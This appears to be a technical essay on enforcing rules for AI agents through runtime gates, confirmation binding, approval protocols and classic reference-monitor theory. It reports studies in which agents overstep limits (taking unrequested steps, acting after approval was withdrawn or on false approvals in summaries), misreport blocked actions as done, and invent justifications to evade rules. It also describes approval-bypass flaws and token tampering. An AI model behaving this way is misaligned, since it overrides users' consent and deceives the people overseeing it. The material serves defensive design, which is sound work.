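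For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed, which means blocking the action, if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Agent-C's algorithm also fails closed if the solver gives no answer, because it discards any call the solver has not found satisfiable.

Failing closed can also harm customers. If the gate is down for a day, a customer could miss the 24-hour window for cancelling a new booking. The airline state machine should therefore record when the request arrived and hand the case to a person. Read-only calls need a separate rule for when a check fails. The failure need not stop the agent from reading a public timetable, but it should stop the agent from opening a customer's profile.

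### Permitted now, or also requested?

A gate can allow a call that obeys every rule but nobody asked for. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) distinguishes whether a step is allowed from whether the user requested it. In its tests, a user gives an agent a project plan, such as a purchase that involves collecting requirements, asking for quotes, choosing a vendor and placing the order. The agent may perform a step only when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete. Code tracks whether each step is to do, blocked, done or cancelled, and marks a step as done only when it has a receipt.

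State-bound gating checks whether the step is permitted now. If $\sigma(v)$ is the status of step $v$, and $\alpha$ is the set of finished steps that the user has asked the agent to repeat, the gate allows $v$ when

$$\sigma(v) = \text{to do} \quad \text{or} \quad v \in \alpha.$$

Request-bound gating adds the condition $v = r$, where $r$ is the step that the user's current request refers to.

State-bound and request-bound gates differ when a user asks for a step that is still blocked. Suppose the user asks the agent to place the order before anyone has chosen a vendor. The agent should say what is missing, but instead it chooses a vendor itself and then places the order. A state-bound gate allows both calls, because choosing a vendor is permitted and unblocks the order. A request-bound gate refuses the choice of vendor, so the order stays blocked. Zhang and colleagues observed this agent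 behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and request-bound gating eliminated it.

The stricter gate depends on which step the user meant. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to identify that step, so the gate, though deterministic, relies on the model's interpretation. If the model picks the wrong step, the gate blocks the right one. The airline machine avoids this problem at execution because the runtime sends only the stored cancellation.

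Request-bound gating also suits some tasks better than others. Zhang and colleagues' users explicitly told the agent to perform steps only on request. But someone who asks a coding agent to fix a failing test expects it to choose many of the intermediate steps itself, and a gate that required a request for each one would make the agent useless.

### Controlling what the model tells the user

A model can still claim that a blocked action happened. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused 86 attempts to complete a step, and in 70 of them the agent's reply read as if the work were done. The agent wrote the attempt and the reply as a single text and received the refusal only on the next turn. When the researchers added a notice in the same turn, none of the replies to 89 refused attempts read as if the work were done.

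Controls on tool calls do not stop an agent from sending a false message. When the model writes a reply instead of calling a tool, Agent-C checks whether the rules allow the task to end there, but not whether the reply is true. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot ensure that an agent's text is correct, so they consider it unsuitable for settings that require interaction with people.

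An output gate treats a message to the user like a proposed action. The runtime holds the model's draft until code has checked whether the current state permits it. For the most important statements, the runtime can use a template instead of the draft.

```
if state == "completed":
    send("Your booking " + receipt.booking_id + " is cancelled.")
elif state == "executing":
    send("Your cancellation is in progress.")
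elif state == "outcome unknown":
    send("We do not yet know whether the cancellation went through.")
else:
    draft = model(conversation)
    send(draft if permitted_text(draft, state) else fallback[state])
```

The sentence "Your booking is cancelled" exists only in the branch that requires a receipt, and code fills in the booking number from that receipt. The model therefore cannot send the sentence before there is a receipt or change the number.

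The last branch is much weaker. In *collecting*, the model has to phrase its own questions, so it could also write "I've cancelled that for you." A search for "cancelled" would catch this sentence, but not "You're all set" or "You won't need to travel on Tuesday." It would also block a harmless question such as "Has the airline cancelled your flight?" A second language model could judge the meaning, but it would also make mistakes. A developer who wants certainty has to limit the agent to fixed messages, which makes it worse at answering unexpected questions.

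Output gating also delays streamed text, which normally appears on the screen as the model writes it. If the gate needs the whole message, the first word cannot appear until the model has written the last. For a message of $n$ tokens, a model that writes $v$ tokens per second, and a check that takes $c$ seconds, the message appears after

$$\frac{n}{v} + c$$

seconds, not counting the time before the model starts writing. With illustrative values of 150 tokens and 50 tokens per second, that is three seconds plus the check. Releasing one sentence of 25 tokens at a time would reduce the first wait to half a second plus the check. But the gate would then approve each sentence without seeing the next, and the runtime cannot take back a sentence that the customer has read. Templates avoid the wait for the model because code produces them immediately.

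### What to tell the model after a refusal

A bare refusal can leave the model stuck. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan, and all five runs failed. Anand and colleagues also saw agents repeat blocked calls when the system offered no guidance.

Their own system returns the rule that the call broke and suggests a call to make next. When an agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, it receives the rule requiring that check and a ready-made `check_distance` call for the route. If an argument breaks a rule, a solver looks for a permitted value. In their example, the traveller asks for business class without an urgent reason, and the system suggests economy. The suggestion follows the company's rules, but the traveller did not ask for it. An agent dealing with a customer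 should get the customer's agreement before making such a change.

Explaining in detail why an action was blocked can also help the model evade the rule. Anand and colleagues found that agents without their system often invented an urgent reason so they could book business class. If the agent could supply the reason as an argument, a message that business class requires an urgent reason would encourage it to invent one. Their system extracts the reason from the original task before the agent's first call, so the agent cannot add one later.

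For the forbidden airline cancellation, the runtime could return this message:

```
NOT RUN: cancel_reservation
Recorded facts: basic economy, no insurance, booked 13 days ago
Rule: no ground for cancellation applies
Retry: no cancellation of this booking can succeed on these facts
Permitted now: explain the decision to the customer
```

The first line gives the model the correct outcome to report, and the fourth discourages another attempt. The runtime still needs a limit on attempts, because the model may ignore the message. Such messages also complicate experiments. Reddy and colleagues point out that some of the improvement they measured may come from the reasons their gates return rather than the blocking itself.

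### StateGate and the agent's own account of its progress

A gate that relies on the agent's own account can approve work the agent never did. Huang and colleagues designed StateGate for this problem. They focus less on forbidden actions than on long tasks in which an agent skips steps or claims results it does not have.

StateGate keeps two records of progress. The agent writes the claimed state, which lists what it believes it has done. A separate program, the orchestrator, maintains the authoritative state, which the agent cannot change. At the end of each stage, a validator checks whether the required files are on disk. If they are, the orchestrator updates the authoritative state and starts the next stage with a new prompt and a new set of tools. If any are missing, the orchestrator gives the agent a list of them and runs the stage again. After a fixed number of failures, it stops the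 whole task.

The distinction also reveals a weakness in Agent-C's tests. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the history. Checking for this record shows that the agent called the tool, but not that the customer agreed, so the approval is part of what StateGate calls the claimed state.

StateGate's evidence is only partly independent of the agent, because the agent produces the files that the validator inspects. Huang and colleagues argue that faking files takes more effort than making a false claim. That makes fabrication less likely, but a file the agent produced is still weaker evidence than a receipt from a booking system.

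Huang and colleagues also offer a four-question test for deciding which written instructions can become gates. An instruction that fails any of the questions stays in the prompt. The examples here apply the test to an airline agent.

| Question | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Can code decide whether the agent has complied? | "Be considerate." |
| Would compliance leave lasting evidence? | "Think through the alternatives before you answer." |
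| Does the rule apply at the boundary between two stages? | "Greet the customer by name." |
| Could the developer delete the sentence without losing other information? | "Insurance covers cancellations for health or weather." |

The first two questions roughly match the idea of a state-decidable rule. The fourth reflects StateGate's other aim of shortening prompts. The insurance sentence fails because the model also needs it to answer customers' questions. A developer who cares only about enforcement can keep the sentence in the prompt and also add a gate.

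The paper's theoretical argument compares instructions with gates. If an agent follows each of $m$ instructions independently with probability $q$, it follows all of them with probability $q^m$. At 95% per instruction, the chance of following all 20 is only 36%. For gates, the corresponding formula is $(1-\delta)^m$, where $\delta$ is the chance that a check fails. Huang and colleagues get perfect compliance by assuming that the checks never fail ($\delta = 0$). If each check had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of full compliance across 20 checks would be 82%.

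Huang and colleagues tested StateGate on one security task, in which an agent had to find a hidden flaw that let users bypass authentication in a Java program. The agent had to extract the program's files, convert them into readable code and trace the login logic. They compared StateGate with a single long prompt and with two workflows built in LangGraph, a library for arranging an agent's steps as a graph. They do not name the model or give the number of runs.

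| | Long prompt | LangGraph | LangGraph with stage gates | StateGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 34.7 | 55.1 | 79.8 | 66.5 |
| Files converted to readable code | 6 | 0 | 25,232 | 178 |
| Files analysed | 6 | 0 | 19 | 178 |
| Flaw found | no | no | no | yes |

The LangGraph version with stage gates relied on the agent to report when it had finished the work within a stage. That agent converted over 25,000 files but analysed only 19. StateGate's agent analysed all 178 files it had converted and was the only one to find the flaw.

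Huang and colleagues report 100% completion of the required steps, but this largely follows from the design, because the orchestrator does not let a task finish until every gate has passed. Finding the flaw is more informative, since no gate could guarantee it, but it is one success on one task, and the paper does not test which part of StateGate was responsible. Huang and colleagues also point out that a gate can make an agent open the right file and report on it, but the agent may still misunderstand the code.

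## When does a confirmation authorise an action?

A customer's "yes" authorises an action only once the runtime has established who wrote it, which action it answers, and whether that action is still the one about to run. European Union payment law addresses a similar problem. Article 5 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, requires that the payer of an online payment see the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. If a customer approves €80 for a garage, a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it to send €800, or to send €80 to another account.

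A tool call can have many more arguments than a payment, and the person's decision may also depend on facts outside the call. For instance, the airline agent cancels a booking by its number, but the customer agrees because of the refund.

### Conditions for a valid confirmation

A runtime can apply the payment rule to any tool call in two steps, one before it requests the person's confirmation and one before it runs the call.

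```
# before asking
action  = (customer, tool, arguments, terms)
pending = (hash(action), expiry = now + 15 minutes, used = false)
show(template(action))

# before running the call
action = (customer, tool, arguments, reread(terms))
allow if answered_by(customer, pending)
     and hash(action) == pending.hash
     and now < pending.expiry
     and not pending.used
pending.used = true
```

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and in practice any change to the data gives a different string. Comparing the two hashes shows whether the call is still the one the person saw. The variable `terms` holds the outside facts that mattered to the decision, such as the refund amount. The last line marks the confirmation as used. It must take effect together with the check, or two copies of the same request could both pass before either marks the confirmation.

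The model must not be able to make `answered_by` true. In Agent-C's tests, the agent recorded the customer's approval itself by calling a tool. A safer runtime takes the answer from the customer's signed-in session and links it to the prompt on the screen.

Real products have failed on several of these conditions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories in which an agent product ran something outside what a user or operator had approved. All of the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 of the cases, nothing changed between the approval and the execution. The table pairs each of five cases with the condition that would have stopped it.

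| What the person approved | What ran | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| a command shown on the screen | the command with arguments that the screen did not show | code displays the complete action |
| one exact command | the same program with other arguments | the hash covers every argument |
| a command in one directory | the command in another directory | the hash covers where the command runs |
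| a script, by its file name | the script after someone had rewritten it | the approval lapses if the file changes |
| a queued action | the action after the operator had tightened the policy | code checks the policy again before running it |

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they illustrate how approvals fail without indicating how often.

Code should also compose the confirmation prompt. If the model writes it, it can leave out a fee or describe the wrong booking, and the customer will agree to something other than the stored call. A template can also omit details. Stately's *Human in the loop*, documentation for a toolkit that builds agents as state machines, includes an example that asks the user to approve a draft but fills in only its subject line. The user would also need to see the recipient and the text.

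Designers have to decide which changes should void an approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval applied to one version of a whole support ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read voided the approval. The system refused harmless updates from all five models as a result. In a separate comparison, approvals tied only to the relevant facts let through all nine harmless cases that a service-wide version counter had blocked.

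### Missing information and missing permission

An agent that cannot proceed may lack a fact or permission. Code can look up a missing fare, but only the customer can agree to pay it. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate, ACG, that keeps separate records of facts and permissions.

ACG stores the customer's instructions, the facts from the database, and everything that follows from them as a graph. Each item has a version number and two yes-or-no labels. An item is available if its value is current, and authorised if the customer permits that value. Suppose a customer sets a limit of $100 and the fare rises from $80 to $120. Once the system has read the new fare, the payment amount of $120 is available but not authorised.

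For a derived item $v$, such as that payment, the rule is

$$
\text{auth}(v) = \text{avail}(v) \cdot
\begin{cases}
\prod_u \text{auth}(u) & \text{inherit} \\
b(v) \cdot \prod_u \text{auth}(u) & \text{bounded} \\
q(v) & \text{confirm}
\end{cases}
$$

where $u$ ranges over the permissions that $v$ depends on. An item that adds no new consequence inherits their authority. A bounded item must also satisfy a stated limit, and $b(v)$ is 1 if it does. The third case covers new consequences that need their own approval, and $q(v)$ is 1 only if the customer has approved the current version. If a customer pays a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate, for example, they lose $152. Agreeing to the booking does not authorise that loss.

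The gate then returns one of three decisions. It allows the action if everything is in order and blocks it if a company rule forbids it, since a customer cannot waive company rules. If a fact or permission is missing, it looks up the fact or requests the permission from the customer. A price limit belongs to the customer, so the customer can raise it.

ACG also limits how much is undone when a user changes their mind. If a customer booking for two passengers changes the second passenger's date, the system discards the flight it chose for that passenger and keeps the approvals for the first. It also avoids redundant questions, so if one missing item would settle two others, it asks only for that item. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest set of requests for the current check. The conversation may still need more turns, because a newly found fact can reveal a consequence that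 needs approval.

They tested ACG on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench. The first two columns of figures give the share of tasks that ended correctly without any unsafe change to the database. The last two give the number of tasks with at least one unsafe change.

| Tasks and model | Safe success, prompt only | Safe success, ACG | Unsafe tasks, prompt only | Unsafe tasks, ACG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
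| Airline (50), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 80% | 8 | 0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 64% | 18 | 4 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50% | 72% | 23 | 2 |
| Retail (114), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 85% | 3 | 1 |
| Retail, GPT-5.6 Terra | 60% | 69% | 15 | 1 |
| Retail, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78% | 83% | 8 | 0 |

The total number of unsafe tasks fell from 75 to 8, while three other gate systems left between 41 and 45. Two separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each change was safe, and a person settled their disagreements. In the eight remaining cases, the reviewers rejected a change that the graph had allowed, so either the developers' rules had missed something or the reviewers were wrong.

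Much of the improvement on the airline tasks came from checking each action. With only a prompt, the three models made unsafe changes in a total of 49 tasks. A version of ACG that checked each action but kept no approvals between actions reduced this to 19. Adding requests for missing items reduced it to 14, and the full system reduced it to 6. Each task ran only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

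In a second test, Wang and colleagues changed permissions or facts just before the gate checked a recorded action. When the simulated customer could answer up to four requests, ACG completed 92% of cases safely. A version that cancelled every approval after any change completed 38%, because it used up the four answers asking again for approvals that were still valid. Reusing old approvals without a check was safe in 25% of cases. The test used fixed rules and no language model, and the team designed it around the problem that ACG solves.

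### Saving a run and resuming it

A person may take days to answer a request for approval. Meanwhile, the server may restart, and the developer may not want to pay for an idle process. The runtime therefore saves the run, stops, and continues from the saved copy when the answer arrives.

OpenAI describes this procedure in the documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the SDK returns the pending call and a copy of the run's state, which the application can store. After approving or rejecting the call, the application resumes the same run, because in a new turn the model could propose a different call. The documentation's short example approves every pending call in a loop without asking anyone, so a developer who copies it still has to add a step that asks a person for approval.

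Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers much longer waits. A program calls `waitForApproval()`, and the company's Workflows service can pause the program for months without keeping an agent running. In one example, the system sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates the request after 24. Another example stops the workflow if the wait ends without an approval. The basic example processes an expense after the wait without checking that it was approved, so developers should add that check.

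Stately treats the wait for confirmation as an ordinary state that accepts only certain events. In its example, an `APPROVE` event sends the draft and a `REJECT` event returns it for revision. Any text the user types counts as a rejection with a comment, so no model has to classify an ambiguous reply such as "fine, I suppose". The machine ignores any event that the saved state does not accept. The airline state machine works the same way.

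Some systems run part of the program again after the pause. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that LangGraph saves the state of the graph and waits indefinitely. When the answer arrives, LangChain warns, the interrupted node restarts from its beginning. In this example, the customer gets the email twice:

```
def refund_node(state):
    send_email("We are reviewing your refund.")
    answer = interrupt("Refund $348?")      # the run pauses here
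    if answer == "yes":
        refund(state.booking_id)
```

A developer raised this problem on LangChain's forum in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*. To run the work before the pause only once, the developer's team would have to split each such node in two. The first would send the email and finish, and the second would ask the question. An idempotency key would also prevent a duplicate email, if the email service supports such keys.

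The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers. In the July 2026 version, a server that needs a person's answer returns a result marked `input_required` instead of keeping the original request open as before, and the client later repeats the request with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). The server may also send a token called `requestState`, which records the operation's progress. The client returns this token with the answer, so a different server can continue the work.

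Because the token passes through the client, a malicious client can alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a token that records step 1 of deleting three files. The client changes it to step 2 and substitutes another file, so the server skips the confirmation and deletes a file that nobody approved.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to protect the token against tampering if it affects authorisation. It also recommends that the token contain the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. These measures do not prevent the token from being reused, so for a payment or deletion the server has to keep its own record of used tokens.

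The Agent2Agent protocol, A2A, lets one agent delegate a task to another. The *Advanced* documentation for AG2, a framework that supports A2A, describes how a task moves to an input-required state and continues once the client supplies an answer. The client gets this answer from a function that returns text, which could come from a person or another model. A separate state covers authorisation. In AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the example message reads "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." A person reading this would know roughly what will happen, but the message contains no exact arguments that a gate could compare with the later call.

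| System | How the run pauses | What happens after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | returns the pending call and the saved state | the same run continues |
| Cloudflare Workflows | holds the workflow until an approval or a timeout | the next step runs |
| Stately Agent | enters a state that accepts listed events | the event triggers a transition |
| LangGraph | saves the graph's state and waits | the interrupted node runs again from its start |
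| MCP | returns an unfinished result | the client repeats the request with the answer |
| A2A | marks the task as needing input or authorisation | the task continues |

All six can wait for an answer, but a pause alone does not meet the conditions for a valid confirmation. Santos-Grueiro compared how three toolkits use the answer. OpenAI's SDK matches the decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. LangChain's approval software matches decisions to pending calls by their position in a list. OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, runs every pending action once the user confirms. Neither LangChain's software nor OpenHands rechecks whether the approval is still valid when the tool runs.

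### Permission withdrawn before the action runs

Suppose an engineer approves the release of a new software version and then withdraws the approval. The agent has already prepared the release. A service that checks only whether the software or its destination has changed will still publish it, because neither has.

Santos-Grueiro proposes checking permission at the commit, the moment when a service makes a change permanent. The approval must still be live and cover the exact change, the facts behind it must be current, any earlier steps must be complete, and the branch of work that the change belongs to must not have been cancelled.

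One approval has to meet all of these conditions by itself. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version and later withdraws it. A gate that checks each condition separately finds a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), so it allows the change. In symbols, with $J$ for an approval and $s$ for a condition, it tests

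$$\forall s\; \exists J: \text{ok}(J, s) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \exists J\; \forall s: \text{ok}(J, s).$$

This error appears only in examples that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 advisories involved it.

One experiment compared commit designs with approvals and tickets in separate services, as they are at many companies. Five models each prepared ticket updates, and the test software then withdrew the approval at different times. In each cell of the table, all 15 runs had the same outcome.

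| Design | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | update ran | update ran |
| Ticket service checks the ticket's version | update ran | update ran |
| Agent's software rereads the approval, then sends the update | refused | update ran |
| Separate step rereads both services before the write | refused | update ran |
| Ticket service uses up a reservation as it writes | refused | refused |

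All five designs allow updates that have a valid approval. The reservation in the last row is a single-use permit from the approval service. It names the exact change and the ticket's version, and it expires after a short time. The ticket service checks the permit and marks it as used in the same database transaction that changes the ticket. The approval service does not issue a permit once someone has withdrawn the approval.

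A permit remains valid until it expires, even if the person changes their mind. In this test, the withdrawal always came before the permit was issued, so the figures do not cover later withdrawals. A shorter expiry time limits how long a permit can be used after a withdrawal, but more legitimate updates then arrive after the permit has expired.

Permits are unnecessary if one service stores both the approval and the record, because it can check and write in a single transaction. Across three such services, an ordinary recheck of the record let through nine of 12 unauthorised cases. A transaction with the full check let none through, with or without Santos-Grueiro's software, COMMITGATE, in front of the service.

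The same problem arose in LangChain's approval software, which pauses a call while it waits for a person. In 23 test runs, the ticket or its approval changed during the pause, and the software then resumed and applied all 28 pending updates without valid permission. The model could not have prevented this, because it had no turn between the change and the execution. In matching runs, Santos-Grueiro added an adapter that checks permission just before the tool runs, and it blocked all 28 updates.

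Agents that do get a turn respond well to an explicit notice. In another experiment, the prompt told each agent to act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. When nothing signalled a change in either, GPT-5.6 Sol broke this rule in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice arrived, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in one run and Sonnet in none. When the agents could instead check the status themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34 runs and broke the rule in two, while Sonnet checked in 12 and broke the rule in 22.

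In three τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro also withdrew the customer's permission just before the first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway in all three tasks, and the official scorer, which compares only the database, gave them full marks each time.

### Approvals in an agent's own notes

Summer Yue's assistant apparently lost her instruction to ask first during compaction. A compaction summary can also contain an approval that no longer exists. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often this happens and whether the agent then acts on the approval.

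Chu gave small open models office and coding tasks in which a separate ledger recorded what each agent was allowed to do. Partway through, the model summarised its work, and a fresh copy of the model continued from the summary alone. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. In the summary, his approval was described as conditional on a maintenance window opening. The fresh copy renamed the folder in two of four runs, but in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler.

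Such summaries were rare. On tasks Chu had kept for testing, two AI readers confirmed a false approval in 1 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B and 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b. Of the 42 false approvals in the test sets, 18 followed a withdrawal and 21 followed a comment by someone with no authority to approve.

When a successor received one of these summaries, it acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs. Neutral filler reduced this to 7, and access to the full history to none. Chu pooled these runs only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48, that was not statistically significant. In the pooled runs, filler reduced violations only for summaries from gpt-oss-20b. Two larger models also wrote false approvals but never acted on them. However, 11 of their 12 cases came from a single task on which gpt-oss-20b also seldom acted.

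When Chu planted a false approval in the summary, the successor took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Appending the true permissions to the prompt reduced this only to 42. A gate that read the ledger before each action would have blocked all 53, because the summary would not affect its check.

### Do people read what they approve?

All these checks protect the link between a person's answer and the action, but they do nothing if the person clicks "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts.

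Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. According to Hyrax, a developer blog discussing Anthropic's data, testers who reviewed prompts by hand blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

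If people and the classifier missed commands independently, using both would catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.136)(1 - 0.89) \approx 0.905,$$

which is only 1.5 percentage points more than the classifier alone. Anthropic published its data to support a change to its own product, so an independent study would carry more weight. The test also involved coding sessions with many prompts. An airline customer who sees one prompt about their own refund has more reason to read it.

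Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. People may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, which has little to do with safety. Even so, a plan gives them a real decision to make, which a request to list the files in a folder usually does not.

This supports asking for confirmation less often. Code can apply any rule that can be decided from the system's state. A person should then see a prompt only when the decision depends on what they want, and the prompt should show the full consequence. One prompt can also cover a fixed set of actions. European payment rules allow this for a batch of payments, with an authentication code specific to the total amount and the named payees.

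Vague instructions cause some unnecessary approval requests. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the original system prompt with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On the development tasks, the number of runs with an unnecessary approval request fell from 278 to 112 out of 1,920, while the number with a necessary one barely changed, from 1,030 to 1,015. The new sentence was accurate because the rules or the user's request named every action that needed approval. In a workplace with unwritten rules, it could stop agents from asking for approval when they should. These counts also don't measure how many necessary requests the agents failed to make, which matters more for safety.

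Removing prompts also has risks. A standing approval covers actions that nobody has seen yet, and several of Santos-Grueiro's advisories involved permissions that covered more than intended. The classifier in Anthropic's test still missed 116 dangerous commands. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of ACG that kept the approval of each exact action but dropped the separate approval of its consequences, such as the lost $152. In that version, unsafe airline tasks rose from 6 to 18 across the three models, though again with only one run per task.

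A developer can reduce prompts without losing this protection by requiring confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, or that involve money, deletion or messages to other people. This depends on classifying the tools correctly. A shell command can list files or delete them, so a single label for the whole shell tool would either require confirmation for routine listings or allow deletions without it.

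## What can such a machine guarantee?

A gate can guarantee that a forbidden tool call never runs, but not that a useful one ever does. The guarantee holds if the software around the gate meets conditions that security researchers set out in the 1970s. Both results come from older work on monitoring ordinary programs, which recent systems for AI agents build on.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a user with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach files above their clearance. Keeping outsiders away does not stop such a user, so Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what the user may do. An AI agent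 also has legitimate access that it could misuse.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. The table applies them to an agent runtime.

| Requirement | What it means for an agent | How a runtime can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Every access goes through the monitor | every consequential action passes the gate, whichever component sends it | a helper agent or a scheduled job calls the booking system directly |
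| Nobody can tamper with the monitor | the agent cannot change the current state, the rules, the stored confirmations or the gate's code | a coding agent edits the file that contains its own permission rules |
| The monitor is small enough to analyse and test completely | the gate is short, deterministic code that reads a few facts | the gate asks a second language model for the verdict |

One computer that the panel examined shows how these requirements interact. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, which ran with most of the hardware's checks switched off, so the monitor was not involved in every access. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor would have solved that problem, but it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

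Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the checks is part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. In an agent runtime, if the code that resends a call after a timeout can send a cancellation without passing the gate, developers have to examine that code as carefully as the gate.

The size limit matters because testing alone proves little. Anderson argued that if a team of testers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown. Similarly, a thousand test conversations without a forbidden cancellation do not show that the gate would stop one in the next conversation.

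### Safety and liveness

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it receives each step of a program just before the step happens and can only let the program continue or stop it. The monitor has no information about later steps. If the steps so far would break the rule, it has to stop the program, even if the next step would correct the violation, because the program might end before that step.

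This restricts the monitor to safety properties, which are rules that something forbidden never happens. Let $\sigma$ be a sequence of steps, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\Gamma$ the set of sequences that the rule permits. The rule is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

In other words, every forbidden sequence reaches a point after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable. "No cancellation without a prior confirmation" meets this definition because once an unconfirmed cancellation has run, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

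A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as a customer getting a refund. No finite sequence of steps can violate it, since the refund could always be the next step. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until they have served the customer, but the seller can stop. Likewise, a state machine can prevent an agent from starting another task before it sends the refund call. But if the model keeps writing useless text or the server fails, the customer still gets no refund.

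Adding a deadline does not solve this. "The refund arrives within seven days" is a safety property, because once seven days pass without a refund, nothing later can undo the violation. But the monitor cannot enforce it, since the deadline can still pass after it stops the agent. The runtime can only respond to a late refund, for instance by handing the case to a person. The monitor can enforce a limit on the agent's own steps. For example, the airline machine can enforce its limit of six questions by refusing the seventh.

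A state machine also cannot enforce some secrecy rules, because a single conversation does not show whether the agent has broken them. Suppose a user asks about another person, and the agent answers "I can't discuss that" if the person is a customer and "I can't find that name" if not. Neither answer reveals anything on its own, but someone who knows both possible answers can tell who is a customer. A monitor that examines one conversation at a time can only enforce a stricter rule instead, such as never looking up another person's name.

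Making a rule stricter cannot violate a safety property, because removing permitted sequences cannot add a forbidden one. Even a gate that refuses every call satisfies every safety property, although it is useless. A proof of safety therefore does not show whether the gate over-blocks, that is, refuses actions it should have allowed.

The gates in agent runtimes usually refuse a call and let the model continue, whereas Schneider's monitors end the program. He shows that monitors that can choose between ending a program and notifying it of the violation enforce the same set of rules as monitors that can only end it.

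### Monitors that change the sequence

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change what the agent does as well as stop it. Suppose an airline has separate tools for cancelling a booking and paying the refund, with a rule that either both run or neither does. A monitor that can only stop the agent has to refuse the cancellation, because cancelling alone breaks the rule, so it also prevents the permitted sequence of a cancellation followed by a refund.

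*More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) describes monitors that can suppress an action without ending the program and insert actions of their own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call a monitor with both abilities an edit automaton. It can enforce the airline's rule in this way:

| What the model does | What the monitor does | What has run |
|---|---|---|
| proposes the cancellation | suppresses the call and stores it | nothing |
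| then proposes the refund | inserts the stored cancellation and lets the refund through | cancellation and refund |
| or ends the conversation instead | discards the stored call | nothing |

Both endings obey the rule, although the rule is not a safety property. The airline machine uses a similar method when it stores a cancellation and sends it only after the customer agrees.

The method works only if the inserted actions succeed. If the cancellation runs and the refund service then fails, the customer has neither a flight nor their money. The runtime can retry the refund, but it cannot make another company's service work. If one system controls both changes, making them in a single database transaction would be safer. As with a refusal, the runtime also has to tell the model that the call has not run.

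### A machine for confirmed cancellations

The rule "no cancellation without a prior confirmation for the same booking" is a safety property, so a simple monitor can enforce it. The monitor needs only two states for a single booking. Schneider calls this kind of machine a security automaton. It stops the program when its current state has no transition for the program's next step.

| Current state | Confirmation | Cancellation | Any other call |
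|---|---|---|---|
| *unconfirmed* | *confirmed* | no transition | *unconfirmed* |
| *confirmed* | *confirmed* | *unconfirmed* | *confirmed* |

A cancellation returns the machine to *unconfirmed*, so each confirmation allows only one cancellation. The sequence "look up, confirm, cancel" takes the machine from *unconfirmed* to *confirmed* and back, and every call runs. In "look up, cancel", the machine is still in *unconfirmed* when the cancellation arrives, so the gate blocks it.

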